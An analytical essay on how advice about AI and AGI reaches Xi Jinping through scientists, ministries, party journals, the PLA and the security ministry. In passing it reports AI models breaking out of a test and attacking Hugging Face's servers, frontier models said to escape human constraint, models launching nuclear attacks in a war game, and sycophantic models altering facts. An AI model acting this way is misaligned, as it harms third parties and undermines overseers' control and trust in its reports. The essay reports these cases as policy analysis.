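In April 2025, Xi said that AI could be an "international public good." Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thought Xi had borrowed the phrase directly from statements like the one the International Dialogues issued in Venice in 2024. If Singer is right, this is a rare visible case of scientists' language reaching Xi.

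ChinaTalk's contributor also suspected a connection but noticed that Xue was talking about safety, while Xi was talking about the benefits of AI, especially for poorer countries that might adopt Chinese technology. Xi had also used similar words about Covid vaccines in 2020, so his speechwriters didn't need Xue to suggest them. At most, Xue's phrase reached Xi without the argument about safety.

Foreigners have some access too. On October 13, 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee who had attended Zhou Bowen's briefing, discussed AI with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school. Tim Cook chairs the board, whose members include global executives and scholars. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), the members praised China's achievements in AI and promised to stay committed to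 its market. Executives with that commitment have little reason to tell Ding anything unwelcome, at least in a meeting that Xinhua covers.

### Do scientists influence policy or justify it?

Much of the evidence suggests that scientists mainly justify what the party has already decided. The AI plan came before Gao's lecture. In the DigiChina forum, independent researcher Kristy Loke traces the 2025 emphasis on applications to principles Xi introduced in 2020. Toner was struck by how little the party's message had changed since 2018, even though the lecturer was different and the technology had been transformed.

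The responses that follow a session also fit this view. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes provincial leaders scrambling to show that they agreed with Xi's remarks of April 2025. In May, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put the session on its compulsory reading list for staff and students, with an essay by Gao as optional reading. After a session on future industries in January 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *Industries of the Future to Be Boosted* (2026) carried experts' responses to Xi's remarks, starting with one from an academician who directs an institute for industrial AI.

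Gao's *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, published in People's Daily two months before Zheng's lecture, shows how completely a scientist can adopt the leader's language. Gao credits Xi with the insight that AI has a "leading goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along behind it. Xi had used the phrase at the session where Gao lectured. Gao or the party's drafters may have given it to him, but by 2025 it was treated as Xi's. Other sentences repeat the 2018 readout almost word for word without quotation marks.

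The evidence that these lectures influence policy comes mostly from the lecturers themselves. Zhang Li, an education researcher, spoke to the Politburo in August 2006, and the following May the government announced free places at six teacher-training universities. Zhou Dadi thought his 2005 lecture had laid a foundation for later energy policies. Jia described the effect of a lecture as "subtle and imperceptible." These men were talking to a state newspaper about the high point of their careers, and the government may already have been planning the policies. They also lectured to Hu, who by Gore's account was less sure than Xi of what he wanted to do.

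The best test on AI is Xi's language about risk, because it changed. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response first appeared together in the readout of April 2025. In January 2026, when the lecturer was a different person, from a telecommunications research institute, Xi used the same formula and added the danger of technology getting out of control, according to the published text of his speech. In July he repeated it to an international audience in Shanghai and said AI must always remain under human control (Xi 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*).

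If the formula had come from Zheng's lecture, it might have faded when the lecturer changed. Zhou Bowen's briefing can't have prompted Xi's warning about loss of control, because Xi gave the warning 12 days earlier. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, found similar mechanisms in China's AI ethics guidelines of 2021 and its revised emergency plan of February 2025. The wording therefore probably reached Xi through documents that officials drafted. Scientists may well have helped write them, in which case they had more influence in committees than in lectures.

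It is harder to say whether engineers tone down the belief that AGI would be decisive. The few public texts support part of the claim. Tan stressed patience, and Zheng's list of challenges makes human-level AI look distant. But a scientist who sincerely thinks AGI is far off is reporting his own view when he says so. The message would be toned down only if he privately thought AGI was near and left that out, or if party staff cut it from his draft.

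Scientists who run state laboratories also have a reason to make AI in general sound important. Gao called it "a strategic high ground in great power competition" and wrote that whoever leads in it will have a greater say in the world. That argument supports spending on laboratories like his, whatever happens with AGI. A leader who hears it will probably think AI will help decide which countries are strong over several decades, rather than expect a single moment when one of them wins.

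Even this is uncertain, since party staff may have picked lecturers who already agreed with Xi. It would be evidence of influence if someone known for predicting that AGI will be decisive gave a lecture, and Xi's language then changed in a way that had no precedent in earlier documents. This has not happened with any session on AI so far.

Xi could also get the idea from Washington. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders increasingly sense that the United States wants to reach AGI first, gain a decisive strategic advantage over China and use that advantage. If an academician told Xi that AGI was decades away, he might worry less about the technology, but he would still have to plan for an American government that believed it was closer.

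## Chinese ministries, the Cyberspace Administration and party journals

If officials drafted the phrases about risk that Xi now uses, their ministries may matter more than his lecturers. Each ministry earns credit for something different, and none has a public duty to estimate when AGI will arrive or how it would affect the balance of power.

### Content, growth, factories and laboratories

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices what people in China can read online. It also serves as the office of a party commission on cyberspace that Xi chairs, so its reports have a short route to him. Its officials have most to fear from a chatbot that gives a politically embarrassing answer, and their registration system covers AI services that could shape public opinion. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* observes that the government does not seem to test new models for hacking or biology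 skills, and that Moonshot released Kimi K3 apparently without close scrutiny. The CAC might hear early about a leap in capability because developers talk to regulators informally, but it learns mostly about political risks from its own procedures.

In July 2026 the CAC published an initiative on governing AI agents. Johanna Costigan, writing in a DigiChina forum, highlighted its section on "respecting diverse governance models." The CAC was treating AI as a matter of order, which each state has the right to keep in its own way. An official who sees AI this way can consider it dangerous without thinking about AGI.

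The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) drafts the five-year plans and helps run the AI Plus program, so its officials get credit for growth. On November 3, 2026, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng announced that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China has no national AI law yet, and the justice minister had made a similar promise in the spring. Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and laws to secure data, computing power and algorithms. A planner might talk about electricity in much the same way, as an input every industry needs and the state should make reliable.

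The NDRC has also begun to talk about risk. In June its vice minister Zhou Haibing told reporters that China would control risks and explore cooperation on AI oversight. But Zhou was paraphrasing Xi, as ChinaTalk noted, so his remarks are better evidence of Xi's message to the NDRC than of its advice to him.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) treats AI mainly as equipment for factories. Its vice minister Xin Guobin said at a press conference in August 2026 that AI was largely integrated into every stage of production, from research to maintenance, and that China had written nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The ministry is responsible for modernizing industry, so Xin had a reason to present adoption favorably.

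The Ministry of Science and Technology has the most to gain from scientific breakthroughs, and it comes closest to describing AI as a contest between states. Its minister, Yin Hejun, called AI "the new focus of global great power competition" in an essay for a magazine that the CAC oversees. Yin also wrote that "development is the greatest security," which treats falling behind as a greater danger than accidents. Of the four bodies, the ministry has the clearest record of treating AI as a route to general intelligence, because it helped found the Beijing institute where Zhu Songchun works on general AI.

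The party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to coordinate science policy. It sits above the ministries, and the science ministry does its staff work. If any civilian body regularly considers whether AGI would be decisive, this is the most likely one, but the commission publishes so little that outsiders can't tell whether it sees AI as infrastructure, a danger or a path to AGI.

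### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that American specialists long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is coming and will transform everything). Johnson argued the opposite in October 2025 in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*.

Johnson starts with the State Council's 2017 plan, which mentions general AI, and then follows the term through local governments. In 2023 Beijing's city government adopted measures to pool computing power, build open training datasets and explore "new paths toward AGI." Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in general AI that year. In April 2025 Shanghai divided AGI into subfields, such as embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or other physical body) and brain-inspired AI. The central government then took over. In June 2025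 MIIT told its units to plan for both general-purpose and industry-specific large models, and in August the State Council issued its AI Plus guidelines, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

By this account, widespread use of AI brings money and public support, which sustain frontier research, and that research gives China control of the technology. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether Beijing prefers AGI or applications.

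The local documents are the strongest part of the case because they name AGI and commit money to it. The evidence about the national leadership is weaker. Johnson quotes the Chinese term for general AI from the 2017 plan but also writes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it. The MIIT meeting was about large models, which companies already sell. The dated targets in the AI Plus guidelines are for adoption, with use of new smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Johnson also cites the Alibaba chief executive's prediction that AGI is certain as a sign of what the party-state believes, but Alibaba sells AI and has its own reasons to say this.

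The five-year plan of March 2026, published after Johnson wrote, is better evidence. It calls on China to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the next sentence covers general-purpose large models separately, so the planners must have meant something else by AGI. Qian still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled." The planners left AGI out of the plan's executive summary, and "explore" is a weak verb in a document full of targets.

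Some prominent Chinese figures also argue against making AGI the priority. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, thinks delivering AI to everyone matters more. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei says China wants AI to solve practical problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions.

Scientists who want AGI have learned to describe it in terms of AI Plus. Qian gives the example of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory whose system feeds records of its own work back into its training. The institute reported that the system had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. American laboratories would probably call this a step toward AI that improves itself, but the institute presented it as research on agents and linked it to the government's adoption targets.

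This labeling could weaken the message to leaders without anyone intending it. A planning official who collects reports on AI Plus would count the Shanghai project as another application. If Xi then read the NDRC's summary, he would learn that adoption was going well, but perhaps not that a Chinese laboratory was automating part of AI research.

Scientists' ideas seem to reach the planners. The plan's pairing of general-purpose models with specialized ones resembles an approach to AGI that Zhou Bowen proposed in 2024, and the planners' interest in "swarm intelligence" resembles that of another scientist, Zhang Yaqin, in a 2025 speech. These similarities don't prove influence, since the planners and both scientists may have drawn on the same discussions.

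The dispute over how seriously China takes AGI is partly about which people "China" refers to. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, suggests first asking what someone means by AGI and who they mean by China. State-funded institutes are clearly pursuing AGI, and Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, found that the leading ones are looking for alternative routes to it through embodied AI. National planners have adopted AGI as a research goal, but their measurable promises are about applications. This evidence shows that AGI is one of Beijing's aims, but not that it is central.

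A government could make AGI a central goal without believing that it is decisive. It might want AGI for prestige, for growth or to replace a shrinking workforce. An issue of the newsletter High Capacity, copied on the site Personal Learnings, contrasts Beijing's apparent lack of interest in a "race to AGI" with a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington, where officials feared that a Chinese AGI would upend the balance of power. None of the documents that Johnson and Qian cite explicitly states such a fear.

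### Terms that change in translation

Some of the disagreement comes from translation. Qian thinks that in 2017 readers could safely take *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean general-purpose AI. The same words now usually mean AGI, so anyone who reads the old plan with today's meaning in mind will see an AGI program that its drafters may not have intended.

| Chinese term | Where officials or party media used it | Possible translations |
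|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) | The 2017 plan and the 2026 five-year plan | "General-purpose AI" or "AGI" |
| 通用大模型 (*tongyong da moxing*) | MIIT's June 2025 meeting and the 2026 five-year plan | "General-purpose large models," the kind behind today's chatbots |
| 占领先机、赢得优势 (*zhanling xianji, yingde youshi*) | Xi's remarks of April 2025 | "Seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage," or "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage" |
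| 内生和衍生风险 (*neisheng he yansheng fengxian*) | Xi's speech of July 2026 | "Inherent and secondary risks" or "endogenous and derivative risks" |
| 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*) | *Qiushi*, November 2026 | "Intelligence explosion" or "intelligence burst" |
| 超级人工智能 (*chaoji rengong zhineng*) | *People's Daily*, January 2026 | "Superintelligence," as distinct from AGI |

Both versions of Xi's April 2025 phrase come from the Jamestown article. The Chinese version has no equivalent of "decisive", and Xi spoke only of moving early and gaining an edge.

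The term "superintelligence" may cause new confusion. In January 2026, *People's Daily* discussed superintelligence as a separate subject from AGI in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). In September, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's decision to call all AI "super intelligence," according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). If a Chinese translator renders the American term literally, an order about ordinary software could look like a program to build machines beyond human ability.

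### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on July 17, 2026. He did not use the term AGI in the speech, which Xinhua published in full. He compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which spread over decades to many countries. In the official English version, *Full text* (2026), Xi calls AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and "a trusted tool for humanity."

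Near the end, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. His warning in January had covered future technologies in general.

Arcesati doubted that Xi meant what foreign researchers call alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match people's intentions. The word "controllable" has long been common in Chinese AI policy, where it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's mention of "inherent" risks may be a better sign of concern about alignment, because it could refer to flaws in the models themselves.

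Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group found the prominence of the risks notable, since Chinese leaders used to leave safety for the end of a speech. Lu thinks officials saw dangerous models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to take the danger seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier. If so, Xi's concern depends partly on what officials tell him about how good Chinese AI is.

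Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk suspected that Xi's Shanghai speech was for show, like his 2017 defense of open trade at Davos, which China followed with economic coercion of its neighbors. Much of the speech was for foreigners. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places and celebrated a new international AI organization based in Shanghai. But in January he had already raised loss of control with the Politburo, where he had no foreign audience to impress.

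### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the theory journal of the party's Central Committee. On November 16, 2026, it published an essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), signed Qing Yuan, which is probably a pen name. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion," AI might develop goals people did not expect and could create "major security risks that threaten human survival."

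*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers could see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence that need not involve AI rapidly improving itself.

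The rest of the essay supports the doubters. The warning is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan does not propose slowing down. The remedies come largely from Xi's July speech, sometimes word for word. The essay recommends that countries begin by cooperating on uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief, a starting point that someone who expected human extinction within a few years would probably not choose.

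However, the reference to human survival goes beyond anything in Xi's speech. Qing Yuan also argues for international cooperation on the grounds that no country can contain the danger alone, and never suggests that the first state to reach an intelligence explosion would dominate the others. A leader who accepted this argument would take advanced AI more seriously but would have no new reason to think that winning a race would be decisive.

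The essay may have been timed for diplomatic reasons. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days later, and Trump said afterward that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The essay would have prepared party officials for such an agreement, and its criticism of "certain countries" for export controls suited China's bargaining position.

### What a party journal reveals about internal advice

*Qiushi*'s publisher has carried quite different views of AI within a few months. In June 2026 its sister journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* ran an article by Yang Jianlei as part of *人工智能越强,我们越需要什么* (2026). Yang called AI a tool of production and denied that it was a "digital life" or an all-powerful black box. He warned that such myths, including panic about machines replacing people, could cause "strategic misjudgment." He argued that China should stop copying the West in piling up computing power and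 use its factories and electricity supply to find its own path.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face's servers. Within days, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary signed Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). It quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans would lose control of AI entirely, gave Yann LeCun's opposing view, and concluded that more and more people considered the risk real. Zhong Yan blamed America's light regulation and argued that China should keep developing AI while governing it better.

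The June and November articles did not have equal standing, so the change between them may be less of a reversal than it looks. The editors of *Red Flag Manuscripts* introduced Yang as one of three invited scholars and offered their views for readers' "reference." *Qiushi* is the more authoritative journal, and it attached no such note to Qing Yuan's essay. The Hugging Face attack had also given editors a real event to discuss instead of a hypothetical one.

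Publication in *Qiushi* shows that the editors thought the warning was safe to print, so Xi had probably not dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe in front of officials who talk to them. Publication does not show that anyone had briefed him on an intelligence explosion. Qing Yuan may have taken the idea from an internal report, from foreign researchers or from Chinese company leaders, who by then were openly discussing AI that improves itself.

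The essay may influence later advice more than it reflects earlier advice. Experts who write internal reference reports now know that they can mention human survival without embarrassing themselves. Xi may soon receive more warnings about loss of control even if the evidence hasn't changed, and many of these warnings would echo his own speech and the essay. Another problem, according to ChinaTalk contributor Lily, is that everyone with the technical knowledge to brief the Chinese government also has a stake in the AI industry. They have more reason to call AI powerful than to recommend anything that would stop their own work.

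Rules would be better evidence of a policy change than essays. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, but Arcesati thought the regulators might be worried about leaking know-how. If the CAC began to test models for hacking or self-improvement before release, or if the comprehensive AI law set limits on them, officials would be acting on the danger that Qing Yuan described. Wang's announcement in November, two weeks before the essay, mentioned no such tests or limits.

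## The Chinese military and security service in their own writings

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, and its advice reaches Xi through the Central Military Commission, which he chairs, without passing through the ministries. The commission's departments plan operations, buy weapons and manage officers' careers. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes a change that shortened the route for ideas about technology. The military's Science and Technology Commission, which is separate from the party's civilian body of that name, used to sit inside a weapons department, but since the reforms that began in 2015 it has become a separate part of the Central Military Commission.

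Two research bodies supply many of the military's ideas. The Academy of Military Sciences has orders to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting. The National Defense University, directly under the Central Military Commission, trains the most senior commanders. In Jost's terms, the military is a silo, so a general could give Xi a mistaken estimate of American AI without any academician or ministry seeing it.

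Outsiders can't read those estimates, so they read the military newspaper PLA Daily and technical journals, whose readers are mostly officers and engineers. An article in these publications may show what a general would tell Xi, or only what Xi wants officers to hear.

### Intelligentized warfare

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND review by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), explains the three stages in which Xi wants the PLA to modernize. Mechanization gives the PLA enough modern weapons. Informatization connects the weapons so that they produce and share data. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) uses AI to manage the data, speed up decisions and run some weapons automatically. In air defense, for example, the first stage supplies a missile, the second links it to distant radars, and in the third an AI system recommends which incoming aircraft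 to hit first.

PLA writers often describe intelligentization as a chance to pass the United States. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve," as a driver might pass a faster car on a bend. The argument requires AI to be a turning point in warfare, but it doesn't require AGI. PLA writers were making strong claims for AI nearly four years before ChatGPT was released. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Li Minghai of the National Defense University had called AI a key "war-winning mechanism."

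According to Liu Zhen of the South China Morning Post, PLA Daily wrote that in the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, AI had for the first time taken part in the whole cycle of operations, from analyzing intelligence to assessing the damage. PLA Daily called AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare and urged the PLA to adopt it faster.

Officers can describe almost any program as part of intelligentization. The PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick thinks it keeps the definition vague on purpose.

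### An article that names AGI

On January 21, 2025, PLA Daily gave a full page to AGI. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), Rong and Hu, who both work at the National Defense University, give the Chinese term for AGI once and then switch to the English abbreviation, so they clearly mean artificial general intelligence and not general-purpose AI. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large-scale computer war game. Xi signed an order giving him a merit citation. This suggests that the military respects Hu, but not that Xi reads his articles.

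Rong and Hu acknowledge a common view that today's AI only improves existing weapons, and they compare such AI with cyberweapons, which they think people once oversold. They argue that AGI would be different, mainly because it would speed up scientific progress as well as operate weapons. In their view, fast, intelligent swarms would then make attacking easier than defending, and the best defense would be to strike first.

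A simple calculation shows why that is dangerous. Suppose a government values peace at 100, a war in which it strikes first at 70, and a war in which its enemy strikes first at 10. If p is the probability that the enemy is about to attack, waiting has an expected value of 100 − 90p, so striking first looks better once p exceeds one-third. Now suppose AGI raises the value of striking first to 90 and lowers the value of being struck first to 0. Waiting then has an expected value of 100 − 100p, and the government would strike once it saw more than a 10% chance of an attack.

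Rong and Hu doubt that AGI would be the "ultimate deterrent" that nuclear weapons are. If commanders refuse to let AGI fire weapons, AGI frightens the enemy much less. If they allow it, they hand life-and-death decisions to a machine they may not be able to control. Since nobody has experience with AGI in war, each side could also easily overestimate what the other's AGI can do.

They come close to calling AGI decisive. They write that a much weaker side might have no chance to act, and that AGI would disrupt ideas about war far more than mechanization or informatization did. They end by urging readers to guard against an enemy's "AGI surprise strike." But they also expect AGI to spread easily, because it is harder to contain than nuclear technology, and they predict an arms race among many countries. A leader who accepted this would fear AGI greatly but might doubt that whoever built it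 first could keep the lead.

The newspaper also printed a more cautious afterword by an editor, Ye Chaoyang, who wrote that whenever people think they are 90% of the way to general AI, they look back and find they may barely have passed 10%.

Much of the article comes from Western debates. Rong and Hu cite Geoffrey Hinton on control, the historian Yuval Noah Harari on language, and an American war-gaming study in which language models launched nuclear attacks. Xi could therefore mistake the article for independent confirmation of Hinton's warnings. The article's English translator found no follow-up in 2025 or 2026, when PLA writers turned to practical matters such as procurement.

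### What larger samples contain

The Chinese military publishes thousands of articles, so no single one can represent its views. Besides Bresnick's review and RAND's, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) examines more than 370 articles from PLA Daily. These writings often mention the "kill chain," the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

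| Review | Sample | What the writers expect from AI | Problems they admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, 59 of them studied closely | A chance to catch up with or pass the US military | Poor combat data, weak sensors, vulnerable networks, AI that commanders can't trust |
| Takagi | More than 370 articles in PLA Daily | Better awareness, decisions, unmanned weapons and influence operations | Malfunctions, biased data, ethical dilemmas, enemy manipulation |
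| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 | Faster kill chains and better logistics | Scarce data, officers who don't understand AI, new kinds of error |

Writers from a naval academy complained that the PLA still keeps some data on paper. Others pointed out that China has little combat data for training AI because it hasn't fought a war in over four decades, and that exercises are a poor substitute. Most of the experts Bresnick studied thought America was ahead. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese military analysts don't think AI will solve every problem, and that some expect it to change the fog of war rather than remove it.

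Neither Bresnick's sample nor RAND's is representative of opinion in the PLA. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and people affiliated with the PLA wrote only 20 of them. His sample also ends a month after ChatGPT came out. RAND's 16 journals include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where an engineer would have little reason to ask whether AGI would change the balance of power. AGI is not among the main themes that Wang and colleagues report, but this may reflect the choice of journals more than the generals' views.

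The two reviews also differ on the danger of war. Most of the experts in Bresnick's review worried that military AI could encourage preemptive strikes and make escalation harder to control. Wang and colleagues found relatively little about escalation and little about AI acting outside human control. They could not tell whether PLA researchers were uninterested, left these subjects to civilians or wrote about them only in secret journals.

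The PLA's plans for AI don't always become weapons. RAND's team found many reports of units using AI to manage warehouses, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up battlefield decisions or coordinate groups of drones. Purchases are better evidence of commitment than plans because they cost money. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found signs that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American hardware. So the PLA takes AI seriously enough to spend money on it, but this doesn't show what its officers think about AGI.

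### The Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, does work that the United States divides mostly between the CIA and the FBI. The state created it in 1983 for intelligence and counterintelligence. China Leadership Monitor describes how the ministry's work on "political security," which includes protecting party rule, has become more prominent under Xi. The ministry reports to the party's top political-legal body, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

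Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine on September 13, 2026. The Chinese text lists six risks in this order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumors and stir up conflict.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. Chen's examples are two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
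3. Foreign spies use AI to gather secrets, and Chinese users leak data by putting it into foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries use technology controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms and outdated laws make society harder to govern.
6. AI is fundamentally changing warfare, and whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative.

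The Straits Times commentary *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) treats Chen's first two items as Beijing's greatest fears and points out that Chen doesn't mention human extinction. The *Qiushi* essay did warn about threats to human survival. The commentary describes the cyber threat mainly as theft of personal information, but Chen's second item is about attacks on critical infrastructure.

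The order probably reflects the ministry's job more than any new finding about AI, since a minister responsible for protecting the party's rule would be likely to put subversion first whatever AI could do. Chen had already called online rumors the most prevalent hazard in an earlier article for the same magazine, according to Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he listed six threats to China in *Qiushi*, starting with foreign-backed subversion and ending with the great-power technology contest.

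Chen's silence about extinction is also only weak evidence of what the Chinese state believes. Martin reports that the Cyberspace Administration published a framework the next day that named "loss of control" as a core risk. Chen may have left that subject to the agency, whose magazine he was writing for.

### What the essay suggests about intelligence on American AI

Chen's examples show that the ministry follows American models closely enough to name them. He presents Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as hacking tools, not as steps toward AGI. If his secret reports do the same, Xi would learn that American AI already threatens Chinese networks, but he would learn little about what a later, more capable system could do.

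However, Chen could have described the two models without help from a spy. American companies had publicized them, and Chen did not allege that anyone had used them against China. If an agent inside an American laboratory had told the ministry about an unreleased model, Chen would hardly have published that information. The essay therefore can't show how good the ministry's sources are, whether its analysts forecast AGI or whether Xi receives their forecasts.

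Part of the essay also repeats Xi's own opinions. In David Cowhig's translation, Chen quotes Xi's instructions of April 2025 in the first paragraph and then goes through eight points from Xi's statements on AI. Jost would expect this of officials who try to find out what the leader thinks. But an official writing for the public has to quote Xi anyway, and Chen might be franker in private.

Chen treated AI as more than a domestic problem, calling it the main arena of global technological competition. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) found similar concerns about military AI in his April article. His claim about holding the initiative is strong, but an army can hold the initiative in a battle without its country gaining a decisive advantage over its rivals.

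Chen also asked for more research on where AI is heading and for a platform to monitor its risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He may think the government doesn't know enough about AI's future. He may also expect his ministry to get some of the money and authority to study it.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hold back

Both the PLA and the ministry gain if Xi thinks American AI is dangerous, and there is a Soviet precedent for officers overstating a rival's technology. Even an admission of weakness that sounds pessimistic about China's prospects can be a request for money. Bresnick cites the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry group, who called the country's sensors inferior and then recommended that the government fund the companies that make them.

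PLA writers also borrow many American ideas. They measure AI's value by how much it shortens the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a concept from an American air force officer. Some of the papers Bresnick studied describe how other militaries, mostly America's, develop AI. If the Pentagon promotes its AI as decisive and a Chinese analyst repeats the claim, Xi may mistake it for his own military's judgment.

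However, PLA Daily has questioned AI's reliability. It argued in an article reported by Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) that AI lacks self-awareness and originality, so commanders should plan and AI should carry out the plans under supervision. The newspaper later warned about models that change facts to suit a user's biases, according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. If staff officers use such models to draft reports for the Central Military Commission, the reports could present Xi's own assumptions to him as analysis.

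The party's need for control also slows the PLA's use of AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China’s PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* notes that generative AI needs large amounts of data, but party rules put some information off-limits to it. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick writes that the PLA's centralized decision-making may keep it from making full use of AI advice. Yet Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making military AI politically reliable, and they suggest that the PLA may assume it will be. That assumption would be much riskier with AGI, which might form plans that no officer had approved.

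Officers also have to think about their careers. Since 2023 Xi has removed a defense minister and a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, among many others. Bresnick considered open criticism of the PLA risky, so he treated recommendations for improvement as indirect evidence of the PLA's weaknesses.

Fear of dismissal probably affects claims about AI and AGI differently. Xi ordered intelligentization, so an officer can safely say that AI will decide future battles. Xi's main public remarks on AI don't mention AGI, so an officer who warns that America will reach it first has to raise the subject himself and may look foolish if nothing happens. Hu Xiaofeng, who had a long record and a citation from Xi, could take that risk more safely than most. If other officers are more careful, Xi will hear many confident claims about military AI and very few estimates of what AGI would add.

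## Historical and statistical evidence on distorted reporting to leaders

No outsider can compare what a Chinese general or minister tells Xi about AGI with what that person knows. But researchers have made this comparison for local corruption and economic growth, and historians have made it for some Cold War weapons.

### Why officials misreport

In China, leaders at each level of government decide the careers of leaders one level below, partly based on reports that the lower level supplies. In *Juking the Stats*, Wallace (2014) assumes that an official manipulates a figure when the benefit exceeds the penalty for exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. If he values a promotion at 10 and the penalty is equivalent to losing 50, he gains on average by cheating as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. That chance is usually lower without a free press.

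The worst example of distorted reporting comes from the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of the late 1950s. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please the central government, which then took its usual share of the reported harvest rather than the real one. Together with Mao's other policies, this caused a famine that killed about 30 million people.

Officials who mislead their superiors still need the truth from their own subordinates, because a scandal lower down can end their careers. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, argue that whether a superior learns the truth depends on whether the superior or the subordinates have the stronger motive and more resources. A superior with a safe job and a small staff will probably learn less than one who is ambitious and well funded.

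### Complaints that never reached the province

Pan and Chen had rare evidence of what a Chinese office knew and what it passed on. In December 2014 someone leaked the emails of the propaganda department of a prefecture, the level of government between a county and a province. From January to November 2014 the department listed 1,412 complaints that people had posted online and reported 590 of them to the province.

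| Subject of the complaint | Listed | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture itself | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to the prefecture's leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

The evidence that the prefecture protected itself remained clear after Pan and Chen allowed for other explanations, such as how many people a complaint affected and whether the province was responsible for the problem. The evidence that it also protected friendly counties is statistically weaker. The department also favored mild complaints, and was 51 percentage points more likely to send up the most positively worded ones than the most negative.

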